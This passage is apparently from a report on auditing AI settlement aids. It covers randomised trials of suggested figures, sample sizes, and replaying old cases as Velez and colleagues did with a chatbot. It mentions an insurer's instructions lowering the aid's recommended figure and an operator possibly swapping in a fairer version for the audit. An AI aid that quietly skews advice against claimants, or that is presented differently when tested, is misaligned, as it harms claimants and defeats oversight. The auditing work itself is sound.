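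Randomising suggestions in real disputes will cost some people money. The auditor can limit the cost by using only figures that independent valuers consider reasonable, and by stopping the trial once the answer is clear. With an index of 0.30, suggestions of £6,250 and £6,750 would produce settlements about £150 apart. Detecting that difference would take about 446 deals in each group.

If an operator refuses to randomise, the auditor can still rerun old cases. Before their covert phase, Velez and colleagues replayed participants' earlier conversations to estimate how often the chatbot would raise basic income. A rerun can show that the insurer's instructions lower the recommended figure by £500, but not how many claimants would have followed that recommendation. The auditor should choose the cases and keep a copy of the version of the aid that claimants used, so that the operator can't submit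 a fairer one for the test.
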